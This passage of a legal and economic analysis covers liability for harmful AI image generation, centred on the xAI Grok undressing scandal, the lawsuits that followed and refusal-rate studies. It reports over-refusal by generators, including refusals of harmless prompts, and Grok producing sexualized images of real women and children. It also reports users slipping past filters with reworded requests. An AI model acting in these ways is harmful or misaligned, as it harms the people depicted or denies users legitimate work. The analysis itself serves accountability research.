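The 0.7% figure is a rough guide, because it comes from text prompts in sensitive categories and from a model that OpenAI has since replaced. The system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 give no rate of wrong refusals, so outsiders can't tell whether the lower rates of harmful output came with more refusals of harmless requests.

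Independent tests fill part of the gap. On 200 ordinary photographs, Yang and colleagues found that the small OpenAI model refused 0.7% of harmless edits and Gemini refused 3.6%. When the photograph was harmless but touched on a sensitive theme, the rates rose to about 7% and 11%. (Their headline figures of 11.5% and 14.0% also include requests to blur or tone down harmful pictures.)

Mistakes vary by generator and subject, and the same generator can be too strict with some prompts and too lax with others. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of the prompts in *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), which tests for stereotypes, and for 44.0% of its prompts about race. One refused prompt asked about Bangladesh's social environment toward women. GPT Image 2 returned no image for 0.3% of the prompts. Yet in the test by Zhu and colleagues, Nano Banana 2 refused only 2.99% of the requests for harmful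 documents and diagrams.

In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested older models on harmless prompts written to look harmful and on matching harmful versions. The generators that handled the harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. Through ChatGPT, DALL·E 3 refused 51.7% of the harmless prompts and responded safely to 82.5% of the harmful ones. Through the service that OpenAI sells to other companies, the figures were 18.5% and 67.4%. Cheng and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT ran the same filters with stricter settings.

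Some errors, however, did not improve safety. Two of the systems refused more of the harmless prompts about crime than of the harmful ones. One prompt for a video game scene about drug smuggling was refused, while the realistic version of the same scene was allowed. Fixing such errors would help users without exposing victims to more harm.

### Who can add a safeguard and who can remove it

| Safeguard | Who can add it | Can a deployer remove it from a hosted model? |
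|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Developer | No |
| Training the model to refuse or redirect | Developer | No |
| Check on the prompt | Developer or deployer | Only if the developer offers a setting |
| Check on the uploaded photograph | Developer or deployer | Only if the developer offers a setting |
| Check on the finished picture | Developer or deployer | Only if the developer offers a setting |

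Some developers let customers adjust the safeguards. The company behind FLUX1.1-Pro, one of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested, lets the customer choose a safety tolerance level. *Why GPT Image 2 Production Safety Matters More Than Speed*, an online article for businesses, advises them to leave the moderation setting on OpenAI's image service at its default and not relax it to reduce wrong refusals. A deployer that relaxes such a setting has made a decision the developer did not make, so it has a weaker claim that the developer should pay for any harm that follows.

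Yang and colleagues tested the same Alibaba image editor through the company's hosted service and as a copy on their own computers. The hosted version blocked only 7.2% of harmful instructions but 61.9% of edits to explicit sexual pictures. The local copy refused nothing, so all of that protection came from the software around the model.

A deployer doesn't have to build its own checks from scratch. OpenAI offers a free moderation model that, according to the company's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), can check images for sexual content, violence and self-harm, but checks only text for harassment and hate. The accuracy scores are for text alone, so a deployer that uses the model to check images doesn't know how often it will be wrong.

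For child abuse images, OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* points deployers to outside classifiers and to tools that compare uploads with databases of known material. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* says that buyers of these classifiers typically can't find out how a vendor trained them or how much they miss.

OpenAI makes deployers responsible for their users' compliance with the law. That is reasonable for a deployer that knows its customers and sees every request. It is harder to defend when a deployer let harm through because it trusted a check whose error rate the developer kept private. xAI is both the developer and a deployer of its Grok generator, and plaintiffs accuse it of omitting safeguards it could have added in either role.

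### Money and time

None of these tests measures how much money it takes to prevent one harmful image. Calculating that would require knowing how many real requests are harmful, what the checks cost to run, and how many refused users give up instead of going to another generator. OpenAI warns that its test prompts don't represent normal traffic. In its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, it also notes that a check that reasons through a written policy can take a lot of time and computing power, but it doesn't give a price. The closest figure is from Zhu and colleagues, whose better check needed 1.57 calls to the model per image instead of one.

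The price of an image puts a rough upper limit on what a provider spends on computing for safety checks, because it includes whatever checks the provider runs. Yang and colleagues paid 1.1 cents an image for the small OpenAI model and 3.9 cents for Gemini, and waited about 18 and 6 seconds respectively. Unless the providers sell at a loss, the computing for checks on a million edits costs at most $11,000 for the OpenAI model and $39,000 for Gemini.

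Wrong refusals probably account for most of the cost. If a harmless edit is worth $5, they would cost about $35,000 with the OpenAI model and $180,000 with Gemini at the wrong-refusal rates for ordinary photographs. That brings the totals to about $46,000 and $219,000, far below the $700,000 assumed for the filter in the photo-editing example. If one edit in a thousand is harmful, and the systems refuse 68.5% and 88.8% of those, as they did on ordinary photographs, each harmful edit refused costs about $67 with the OpenAI model and $246 with Gemini.

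These estimates are low because they leave out the cost of the staff who write the policies, train the classifiers and review difficult cases. They also count every refusal as a harm prevented, although some refused users will find another generator. A large provider can spread its staff costs over billions of images, but a small deployer that has to build its own checks can't.

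## Grok on X: one company as developer, deployer and host

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had no trouble spreading such costs. At the end of 2025 it trained the Grok models, ran them on its own computers, offered them to the public and owned X, the social network on which many of the finished pictures appeared. It was developer, deployer and host at once. (SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and has since renamed it twice, but most court papers still call it xAI.)

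### From "spicy mode" to the January restrictions

Grok gained a photorealistic image generator in December 2024. In October 2025 xAI announced a "Spicy Mode" for Grok Imagine, its newer image and video generator, and offered it to creators of "edgier, more visually daring narratives". Musk had already defended the mode by recalling that VHS beat Betamax, apparently because pornography was easier to find on VHS. Martin, Chalos, Sugar and colleagues' *Class Action Complaint* (2026), written for children suing xAI, uses this history to argue that the company chose sexual content while its main rivals were blocking it.

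On December 29, 2025, X gave users a feature for altering photographs. Anyone could also tag Grok's account under a stranger's photograph and ask for a change, and Grok would post the result publicly as a reply. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that users then flooded the account with requests to undress women and children in real photographs. Grok was not supposed to make fully nude pictures, so people asked for transparent clothing.

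On January 8, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. On January 14, it said it had stopped the account from putting real people into revealing clothing in images. Neither restriction covered Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual pictures in private.

### How many images

Two groups independently estimated the scale. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, studied a random sample, and Conger and colleagues used X posts collected by an analytics company.

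| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 29 to January 8 | December 31 to January 8 |
| Pictures Grok posted | About 4.6 million | Over 4.4 million |
| Pictures examined | 20,000, chosen at random | 525,000, from January 1 to 7 |
| Method | An AI model sorted them; people checked those of children | Two AI models sorted them; people checked a selection |
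| What counted | Sexualized images of men, women or children | Sexualized images of women |
| Result | 65%, or about 3 million | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |

The Center's estimate that about 23,000 pictures appeared to show children is based on 101 pictures in its sample. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The estimate of 3 million sexualized pictures depends more on definitions, because the Center counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualized. The Center also did not look at the original photographs or the prompts, or try to establish whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the 3 million may therefore show people who wanted the picture, or people who do not exist.

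Even the lower estimate is very large. Conger and colleagues compare it with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

### What the restrictions changed

Grok posted 311,762 pictures in the nine days before Musk's posts and about fourteen times as many in the nine days after. The later pictures included 1.8 million sexualized images of women. Even if every earlier picture had also been one, at least 1.5 million of the 1.8 million would have been additional, so more than four-fifths of them depended on something that changed around New Year. The count doesn't show how much of the increase came from the new feature, Musk's promotion or users copying each other, but the company controlled the feature and its owner did the promoting.

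The evidence from after the restrictions is less precise. Conger and colleagues report that the paywall significantly reduced the number of pictures. But a paywall raises the price, and in Hay and Spier's model a higher price can drive out harmless users while harmful ones stay. A subscription that included the feature cost $30 to $40 a month in March 2026. Few people would pay that to edit a holiday photo, but the hypothetical abuser who valued his picture at $50 would. The paywall did have the advantage that people who pay by card are easier to trace. Without the proportion of pictures that were sexualized after January 8, it is impossible to tell how much of the drop was in harmful pictures.

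On January 14, two weeks after the craze began, xAI put in place a filter that targeted the harmful requests themselves. Afterwards Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis, the most common kind on X, but the filter missed many variations, such as requests for leotards and one-piece swimsuits. In February, Reuters reporters found that Grok still sexualized pictures of people even when the user warned that the people pictured had not consented, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026).

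Oregon's lawyers also note that xAI and X sent the national CyberTipline 220,234 reports of suspected child exploitation in January, up from 116,850 in December. The increase is weak evidence about the safeguards, because a company that starts looking harder also files more reports.

### The victims' suits

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on January 15. She says that Grok made sexual images from real photographs of her, including some from her childhood, and that the company did not remove the images when she asked (Bloomberg Law, *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images*, 2026). She calls Grok "unreasonably dangerous as designed", a phrase from product liability law.

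Eight days later a South Carolina woman filed a class action in the federal court for Northern California. According to Hendrix (2026), *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, she alleges that she posted a photograph of herself fully dressed and found the next day that Grok had posted a version of it in a revealing bikini. She says the image stayed up for three days, more than a hundred people saw it, and X refused to take it down. Her eleven claims include product liability, negligence, defamation and invasion of privacy. The case now has four plaintiffs, one of them a man. The fourth, who is not alleged to use X, says her father used Grok to alter pictures of her as a child.

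Martin and colleagues filed a third suit in the same court in March for three Tennessee girls, one of whom has since turned 18. Someone the first girl knew had made sexual images from school photographs of her and at least 18 other girls, and traded the ones of her online. Police arrested him in December. The girls' claims include defective design, public nuisance, and a claim under a federal statute that lets a child victim collect either her actual losses or a fixed $150,000. They want to represent every child whose photographs Grok sexualized, a group they say numbers at least in the thousands.

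The man who made these pictures used another company's app, not X or xAI's own app. The plaintiffs believe this app sent his requests to Grok on xAI's computers. If so, xAI was the developer and also ran the model, the app's company was the deployer, and services such as Discord and Telegram were the hosts.

By November, SpaceX faced more than a dozen suits from individuals. In Britain, member of parliament Jess Asato is suing over sexualized pictures of her, and the company argues that an obviously fictitious image cannot breach anyone's privacy. That argument may work against a claim that Grok revealed something true about her, but it is a weak response to a claim that the pictures humiliated her. It also does not fit the Tennessee pictures, which the first girl could not tell from real photographs.

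SpaceX has the money to pay these claims. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) says the company has set aside more than half a billion dollars for these and other claims. That would cover about 3,300 awards of $150,000.

### The missing safeguards and the risk-utility test

The plaintiffs name much the same missing safeguards in all of these suits. Martin and colleagues give the longest list:

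- removing sexual material from the training images
- training the model on human feedback to avoid abusive content
- paying outsiders to attack the model before release
- blocking prompts that ask for sexual or abusive content
- standing instructions to the model not to make it
- checking each finished picture before the user sees it
- comparing files with databases of known abuse images
- watermarks, clear rules for users, reports to the authorities and quick removal

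Their allegation that xAI used none of the standard methods goes too far, since they also quote a standing instruction to Grok not to make sexual images of children. xAI also had rules against such images and sent reports to the authorities. The real dispute is over testing and filters. The South Carolina woman's lawyers say that xAI did no proper testing and that its published instructions placed no restrictions on adult sexual content.

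Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiffs have to show that a safer design was worth its cost. The crudest alternative was not to offer the feature. Over the nine days that Conger and colleagues studied, this would have prevented 1.8 million sexualized images of women, but users would also have lost 2.6 million other pictures. At $5 each, the value assumed earlier for a harmless edit, the lost pictures were worth $13 million, or about $7 for each sexualized image prevented. If only one in ten of the sexualized images showed somebody who had not agreed to it, the other nine count as harmless pictures lost, and the cost rises to about $117 for each harmful image prevented. Most juries would put the harm of a public sexual deepfake far above that.

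Filters would have been much cheaper. Yang and colleagues' tests of two hosted generators implied costs of about $67 and $246 per harmful edit refused when one edit in a thousand was harmful. About two in five pictures on X were sexualized images of women, so the same calculation gives about 11 cents and 40 cents. These figures leave out staff costs and the users who would have tried again, and neither generator was Grok. But even if the figures were a hundred times too low, the more expensive filter would cost only $40 per image stopped.

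The marginal version of the test also favours a second filter. In OpenAI's tests, adding a prompt check to the image check caught only another 60 of 685 violating pictures, but the same proportion of 1.8 million is about 158,000.

Martin and colleagues argue that filters are not enough, because a model able to make sexual pictures of adults can't be reliably prevented from making them of children. They conclude that the only safe design makes no sexual pictures at all. OpenAI's results support the factual part of this argument, since a few violating pictures got past every check. But the test compares costs and does not demand certainty, and a total ban would also deny adults lawful fictional pictures. A narrower design would refuse to sexualize uploaded photographs and still allow sexual pictures of fictional adults. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*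 (Popular AI, 2026) quotes Musk as writing on January 14 that Grok's adult setting was supposed to allow some nudity of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)". The narrower design would therefore have blocked almost nothing that xAI says it wanted to sell.

Another inexpensive measure would have been to let every X user decide whether Grok could edit their posts, as a large group of state attorneys general asked xAI to do in January. People who post their own photographs could then have prevented some of the harm, which the colleague in the earlier example could not do. The measure would not have helped anyone whose picture a stranger uploaded to the app.

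xAI's later improvements will probably play a smaller part in court than common sense suggests. Under the federal rules of evidence, plaintiffs can't use a repair made after the injury to prove that the original design was defective. They can use it to show that a better design was feasible, if the company disputes that.

### xAI's replies and the rulings so far

The company blames the users. In a November 2026 statement, quoted at length in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026), it said that the people who made such pictures deliberately broke its terms of service and worked hard to get around its safeguards. It also said that classifiers check every prompt and output, and that it tightened them promptly when people found ways to misuse Grok earlier in the year. It reports offenders to the police and has sued at least two.

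This is the argument from malice, that a maker faces opponents who adapt to every safeguard. It partly applies to the people who switched from requesting bikinis to requesting transparent clothing, but less to the many other users on X who typed a plain request in public, under their own accounts, and got what they asked for. Virginia's investigators also say that users learned from Grok's own replies which words to avoid, which would leave the company little basis for blaming users who got around its safeguards.

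xAI has also fought over where, when and by whom the cases can be brought. X's terms send disputes to a federal court in northern Texas. In St. Clair's case the New York judge refused an immediate order against the company, and by July had decided to send the case to Texas. He declined to delay the move while she asked the Second Circuit to stop it.

In California, xAI argued that the three plaintiffs who use X had clicked "Got it" on a notice of new terms and kept using their accounts. Their lawyers replied that xAI had not shown which screens the plaintiffs saw, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. xAI also asked to pause the case during related criminal proceedings. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the judge refused in September 2026 to pause or transfer the case. In July he had refused to make the plaintiffs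 use their real names, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable.

These rulings affect deterrence even though they don't decide who is at fault. In the photo-editing example, the company dropped its safeguards one by one as fewer victims sued. Victims of sexual deepfakes are especially unlikely to sue if they must attach their names to the pictures or travel to a distant court. Class actions strengthen deterrence because a few plaintiffs can bring claims for thousands of people.

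The terms of service can bind only people who agreed to them, and a victim can appear in a picture without having an account. Whether she has to sue in Texas therefore depends on whether she is also a customer.

### Section 230 and a picture the service made

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information as its provider, so one picture can have two providers.

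xAI can argue that the user is the provider. He chooses the photograph, writes the instruction and supplies the unlawful idea, and Grok makes nothing until somebody asks. Courts have often protected services that offered neutral tools which their users put to bad use. One of Musk's admirers made the popular version of the argument when he said that blaming Grok was like blaming a pen. In its Minnesota case xAI calls Grok's output images and videos "that users create".

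Minnesota's lawyers have strengthened this argument, perhaps unintentionally. They were defending a state law that bans software for undressing people in images, and to show that the law restricts a tool and not speech, they told the court that Grok Imagine only helps users make content. xAI could quote that in California, where the victims have to prove nearly the opposite.

Martin and colleagues call each picture "the model's own creation". The user controls no step after the prompt, and the children's photographs were lawful until xAI's computers altered them. This matters because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind the California judges, withholds protection from a service that materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. The user asked for a false body, and the model drew it and, unlike a pen, added details the user never specified. In many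 of the X cases, Grok's own account also published the result, so the company was also the speaker in the ordinary sense.

Plaintiffs can also get around the question with a design-defect claim, because Section 230 applies when a claim treats the service as a publisher, and a design-defect claim concerns the company's decisions as a maker. On this ground, the Ninth Circuit in 2021 let parents sue Snap over a feature that displayed a user's speed, after a fatal car crash. The statute also has an exception for certain claims over sex trafficking, which may be one reason Martin and colleagues included one.

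The Toronto lawyer David Himelfarb says in ABA Journal's *Should AI companies be held liable for deepfakes?* that the old defence of merely hosting users' content "is falling apart". He is probably right about pictures that Grok generates, but the defence still fits when a user makes a picture elsewhere and posts it on X, because X is then only a host.

If Section 230 covers Grok's pictures, only users can owe damages for them, and in Hua and Spier's model a platform with no liability does no blocking. xAI did some blocking anyway after a public outcry and threats from several governments, but by then Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women.

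### The states and the regulators

On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue over Grok. Both rely on consumer protection law and allege that the companies misled the public about their safeguards. Oregon also claims that offering Grok without adequate protection was an unconscionable trade practice. Because these claims rest largely on the companies' own statements, Section 230 is a smaller obstacle for the states than for the victims.

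The penalties are up to $2,500 for each willful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon, so the total depends on how the courts count violations. Oregon wants to count each misleading statement, omission or unconscionable tactic separately. Counted that way, 100 violations would cost at most $2.5 million in Oregon, which is small for SpaceX, though both states also want court orders and the return of profits. Neither state's penalty depends on how many people Grok's images hurt. Such suits can punish false assurances, but they give a company no steady reason to prevent each additional harmful image.

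Outside the courts, the European Union opened formal proceedings in January, and Britain, South Korea, Canada, Brazil and California's attorney general also began investigations.

Minnesota went furthest, with a law against AI tools that realistically undress identifiable people in images. xAI sued to block the law, which took effect on August 1. On September 4 a federal judge refused to block it, but on October 2 an appeals court suspended it while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

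In the dispute, xAI's own witness described the undressing function as an editing feature that the company can switch off selectively, and xAI changed Grok in Minnesota before the September ruling. But the company says complying would also block harmless edits, such as satire and restored family photographs. Its lawyers calculated that 100,000 banned pictures could cost it $50 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk's xAI sues Minnesota over nation's first AI 'nudification' law* (2026). That is $500,000 a picture, regardless of the care taken. A penalty that far above the usual harm would make any company block too much, so xAI's objection to its size is fair, whatever the merits of its free-speech claim.

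### The company or the user

Because one company develops Grok, deploys it and hosts its images on X, a court would not have to divide the loss between a developer and a deployer. The company would bear both shares and could choose the cheapest mix of training, filters and image removal. The only other party that could be made to pay is the user.

The user can still avoid the harm most easily, by not asking for the image. Whether the threat of having to pay would deter him depends on his chance of being caught, which can be roughly estimated from xAI's figures. In 2026, up to late July, the company suspended 50,000 accounts, sent 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for child exploitation and counted 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 200 suspended accounts, half the 1% chance assumed in the invented example. The true rate could be higher, because arrests lag behind reports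 and one person may hold several accounts. But these cases involve children, and police work hardest on those. The chance is presumably lower for someone who undresses an adult colleague in an image.

xAI also affects the chance of finding an offender. Oregon's lawyers say that of the more than 135,000 reports xAI had sent since the start of 2025, fewer than 13,500 initially contained enough information for investigators to act on. If only users had to pay, xAI would have little financial reason to improve its reports. Making it cover whatever its users could not pay would give it one, because it would gain from every offender it helped to find.

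Residual-manufacturer liability therefore suits this case better than it suits guns or lawnmowers. xAI sees every request and can refuse the harmful ones, at a cost of cents if the estimates above are roughly right, so it doesn't have to raise prices for everyone else. The user should still pay first, as far as he can, because he meant to do the harm and would have even less reason to stop if he expected the company to pay.

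## xAI's suit against a Grok user, and liability for the person who prompts

In July 2026 xAI sued a 67-year-old South Carolina man in a federal court in Texas, alleging that he had used Grok to turn ordinary photographs of children and adults into sexual images. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that no AI company is thought to have sued a user over its own model's output before. Microsoft sued people in 2024 for misusing its image generator, but it accused them of stealing access keys and hacking the service, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026). Nobody has produced evidence that the South Carolina man hacked anything.

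### The contract claim

State investigators arrested the man on February 26 after CyberTipline reports led them to him, according to the South Carolina Attorney General's *Four Upstate men arrested on Child Sexual Abuse Material charges* (2026). He faces eight felony counts, each punishable by up to ten years in prison, for allegedly possessing and distributing abuse images. The announcement does not mention Grok, and he is presumed innocent.

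xAI's own claim is for breach of contract. Its terms forbid users to undress real people in pictures, sexualize children or violate anyone's privacy. The company alleges that he opened several accounts and wrote "misleading prompts" to get past Grok's safeguards, as reported by Maruf, in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*. It wants a declaration that he broke the terms. Brittain (2026), in *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*, adds that it is asking for unspecified damages and an order permanently blocking him from Grok.

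xAI also wants him to cover whatever his alleged victims may cost it. Its terms include an indemnity clause, by which the user promises to bear the company's losses from claims connected with his use. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material) found no sign that any of these victims had sued xAI, so the losses may never arise. By early December neither a reply from the man nor a ruling seems to have become public.

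xAI has also used its terms against an alleged victim, Ashley St. Clair. It sued her in the same Texas district, before the same judge, alleging that she broke the terms by bringing her case in New York. Her lawyers called this "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026).

### Recourse

A firm exercises recourse when it pays a victim and then recovers the money from the person who did the harm. The right can come from a contract, as in xAI's terms, or from the general law, which often lets a defendant who has paid more than its share collect from the others. Recourse does not bind the victim, who can still collect from the firm.

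The effect on incentives depends on how often the firm recovers its money from the user. Let d be the harm, w the user's assets and q the chance that the firm finds him and collects. The user expects to pay q × min(w, d), and the firm bears the rest of d. In the photo-editing example (a $10,000 harm, $2,000 in assets and a 1% chance), the user expects to pay $20 and the firm $9,980, so the firm keeps nearly all its incentive to run a filter. If users were always solvent and easy to find, the firm would recover everything and lose that incentive, but users would expect to pay the full $10,000 and so have a strong reason not to ask for the picture.

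Recourse therefore divides the loss in the same way as Hay and Spier's residual-manufacturer liability, but the firm pays the victim first and then uses its account records to pursue the user. Under Hay and Spier's rule, the victim must first pursue a user she may be unable to identify.

Recourse works only if the victim can first collect from the firm. If Section 230 protects xAI, the company has no damages to pass on, and recourse gives it no new reason to prevent harm.

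Suing users is also a poor way to raise money, since a firm might spend $20,000 on lawyers to collect $2,000. By November xAI had sued at least two users, or about one for every 26,000 accounts it had suspended by July. The publicity is probably worth more to the company than any damages, and it may deter a few abusers.

The indemnity clause is also badly aimed. The current version, in the *Terms of Service* (2026) of SpaceXSI, as xAI is now called, makes the user cover any loss or legal fee related to his use of the service, without limit and even if he did nothing wrong. The company normally caps its own liability to the user at $100 or the amount he has paid, whichever is greater. A homeowner whose satirical picture provokes an unfounded defamation claim could lose far more under this clause than an abuser with no assets.

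Texas law, which governs the terms, may narrow the clause. Since *Ethyl Corp v. Daniel Construction* (1987), Texas courts have enforced a promise to cover another party's own negligence only if the contract states it explicitly, and they later extended the rule to strict liability. The clause xAI quotes in its complaint mentions privacy claims and harm from generated content, but not xAI's own fault. If victims win because xAI was negligent about safeguards or its product was defective, xAI may have to bear the loss itself.

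A contract also deters only people who know what is in it. Birhane (2026) examined the terms of six generative AI services from an EU consumer's viewpoint and raised concerns about how they assign responsibility and liability. Few users expect that accepting such terms could make them pay a company's legal bills, and earlier research had shown that users understand the terms poorly.

### The case for charging the user

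The argument for user liability does not depend on xAI's contract. The user is still the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can most easily prevent the harm, because he knows the picture's purpose and whether the person in it consented, and he can choose not to request it.

Holding the abuser liable also avoids burdening other users, whereas a filter refuses some harmless requests and a firm that pays for its users' wrongs may raise its prices. He is liable for what he makes whichever tool he uses, even if he switches to another app after one refuses him or runs an open-weight model at home.

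Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, has long argued that users should answer for what they do with a platform's tools. He still objects to xAI's suit, because Musk promoted the undressing craze and the company built the feature that made it easy. He also points out that the breach-of-contract argument is not limited to crimes, so a company could use it against anyone who breaks any of its rules. Both objections are more about xAI's suit than about whether users should be liable. A user who deliberately makes a sexual deepfake should owe damages even when the company is also at fault.

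In its first official response to the scandal, X blamed users who prompted for illegal pictures and warned them of suspensions and legal consequences, but announced no changes to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). Whether such warnings could replace a filter depends on the consequences abusers actually face.

### When the threat of damages works

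A user who cares only about money will refrain if

p × min(D, w) > g

where p is the chance that he ends up paying, D the award, w his assets and g what the picture is worth to him. The award appears only inside the minimum. Once D exceeds w, a court can double it or multiply it by ten and the left-hand side stays the same.

The table gives the expected payment for three invented users.

| User's assets | 1% chance, $10,000 award | 1% chance, $150,000 award | 5% chance, $10,000 award |
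|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $20 | $20 | $100 |
| $20,000 | $100 | $200 | $500 |
| $200,000 | $100 | $1,500 | $500 |

Raising the award fifteenfold doesn't change what the poorest user expects to pay, and only doubles it for the middle user. A fivefold increase in the chance of having to pay has a greater effect on both. Only the richest user's expected payment rises more with the larger award. If each user values the picture at $50, a 1% chance of having to pay deters all but the poorest, and a larger award would not deter him either.

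The chance p is small because several things must happen before the user pays. Suppose that half of victims find out about the picture, a fifth of those can identify the maker, a quarter of those sue, and four-fifths of those win and collect something. Then p is 2%, and the user with $2,000 expects to pay $40, which is still less than the picture is worth to him. Doubling any one of the first three figures would raise the expected payment to $80, enough to deter him.

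A user can lose future earnings as well as savings, because American courts can order an employer to hand over part of a debtor's wages. Bankruptcy does not normally wipe out a debt for willful and malicious injury. A student with $2,000 in the bank and forty years of work ahead may therefore have much more at stake than the table shows. But the victim has to keep collecting for years, and the prospect of this debt deters the student only if he thinks about it before he types the prompt.

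### Anonymity, age and borders

Most cases probably fail at identifying the user. E-mail addresses are free, and the South Carolina man allegedly had several accounts. The provider's records are usually a better lead. Reports that online services sent to the CyberTipline led investigators to three of the four men whose arrests South Carolina announced together.

How useful those reports are depends on the information in them. According to Techdirt, a Wyoming plaintiff who says her stepfather used Grok to abuse a childhood photograph of her alleges that xAI reported only the original picture. She also alleges that xAI did not respond when police asked for the generated images and his internet address. If that is right, xAI made it harder to catch a user, even though it wants users to bear the blame.

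Many users are also too young to have money for damages. Grok's minimum age is 13. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), in force from April, only urged parents to monitor their teenagers carefully. The October version makes parents "responsible for all use of the Service". This resembles Shavell's remedy of extending liability to someone with money and some control over the wrongdoer. A parent has both, though less control over a teenager's phone than an employer has over a delivery van. But a parent who never saw the terms can deny having agreed to them, and American courts generally let minors void their contracts.

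Suing a user in another country is also harder. A victim may win in her own country and then have to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment against a user with little money. The firm has an easier time because SpaceXSI's terms, which send most disputes to Texas and those of European consumers to Ireland, reserve the company's right to sue a European user in the user's own country. A victim who has sued a hosted provider can leave the provider to pursue the user, which is another advantage of recourse.

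### Prison and the DEFIANCE Act

Criminal law can deter someone who has no assets. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, allows up to two years in prison for knowingly publishing intimate images of an adult without consent, including AI-made images, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Unanimous Senate Vote*. The maximum is higher when the victim is a child. Even a 1% chance of the two-year maximum is an expected sentence of about a week, which most people would not risk for a picture worth $50 to them.

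In practice the chance is the weak point again. The first conviction under the Act came in April 2026, eleven months after the president signed it, according to LeoDex's *TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes law*. The 244 arrests that xAI reports are a more substantial number, but they concern children, for whom older and harsher laws also apply. The Act's crime is publishing, so a user who makes a sexual deepfake of an adult colleague and keeps it to himself does not commit it. (The Act also makes hosts remove images on request.)

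The DEFIANCE Act would add a civil claim. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a victim could claim either $150,000 ($250,000 if the image is connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment) or her actual losses plus the defendant's profits. Courts could add punitive damages and legal fees and order the images deleted. She would have ten years to sue from the day she discovers the image or turns 18, whichever is later, and could use a pseudonym. Labelling the image as fake would not be a defence.

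The bill text published by the U.S. Congress covers anyone who knowingly shares such an image, or who produces or possesses one with intent to share it. It also covers anyone who "knowingly solicited and received" one. Someone who types a prompt into an image generator also solicits and receives a picture, though Congress presumably had in mind people who order pictures from other people. If courts apply this clause to prompting, the bill covers private users, whom the criminal offence does not. In every case the defendant must have known, or recklessly disregarded, that the person shown did not consent.

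That requirement makes the bill hard to use against a firm whose software generates millions of images without anyone looking at them. According to Riverfront Times' *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January*, the bill makes the individuals who create and share deepfakes liable, but not the platforms where they appear.

A user who has only $2,000 is no more deterred by the $150,000 than by $10,000. The procedural parts of the bill may matter more. Letting victims use pseudonyms and giving them ten years to sue should persuade more of them to do so, and the fixed sum means they don't have to prove how much the humiliation harmed them. If these changes raised the share who sue from a quarter to a half, the expected payment in the example above would pass $50. But a lawyer who works for a share of the winnings will still turn down a case against someone with no money, and the bill does not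 help victims identify the person to sue.

The Senate passed the bill on January 13, 2026, but the House had not voted on it by early December. Fight for the Future's campaign page *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* warns that supporters will have to start again in a new Congress if the House doesn't vote before it adjourns.

### How mock jurors moved the blame

When a victim can sue both the user and the firm, a jury may have to divide the fault between them. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, a November 2026 experiment by Nguyen and co-authors with 199 American participants, tested how people divide fault when an AI system is involved. Its four scenarios were a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. Each participant judged two of them in three phases.

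In the first phase, the participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. About 36% blamed the AI system in at least one scenario. They did so more often when the deployer had helped to cause the harm (37% to 40% of verdicts) than when it had not (10% to 16%). In the second phase, the researchers told the participants that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault among the other three.

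The deployer is the natural party to bear the machine's share of fault, as an employer answers for its employee. Many participants assigned some of that share to other parties. Three of them divided fault for the leaked manuscript the same way but reached three different results. The last two columns, which are not from the paper, show what a victim with a $10,000 loss would collect if the user had $2,000.

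| | Victim's fault | Deployer's fault | User's fault | Collected if each pays only its share | Collected under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, before (AI system 15%) | 10% | 40% | 35% | – | – |
| Participant A, after | 10% | 55% | 35% | $7,500 | $9,000 |
| Participant B, after | 12% | 47% | 41% | $6,700 | $8,800 |
| Participant C, after | 25% | 30% | 45% | $5,000 | $7,500 |

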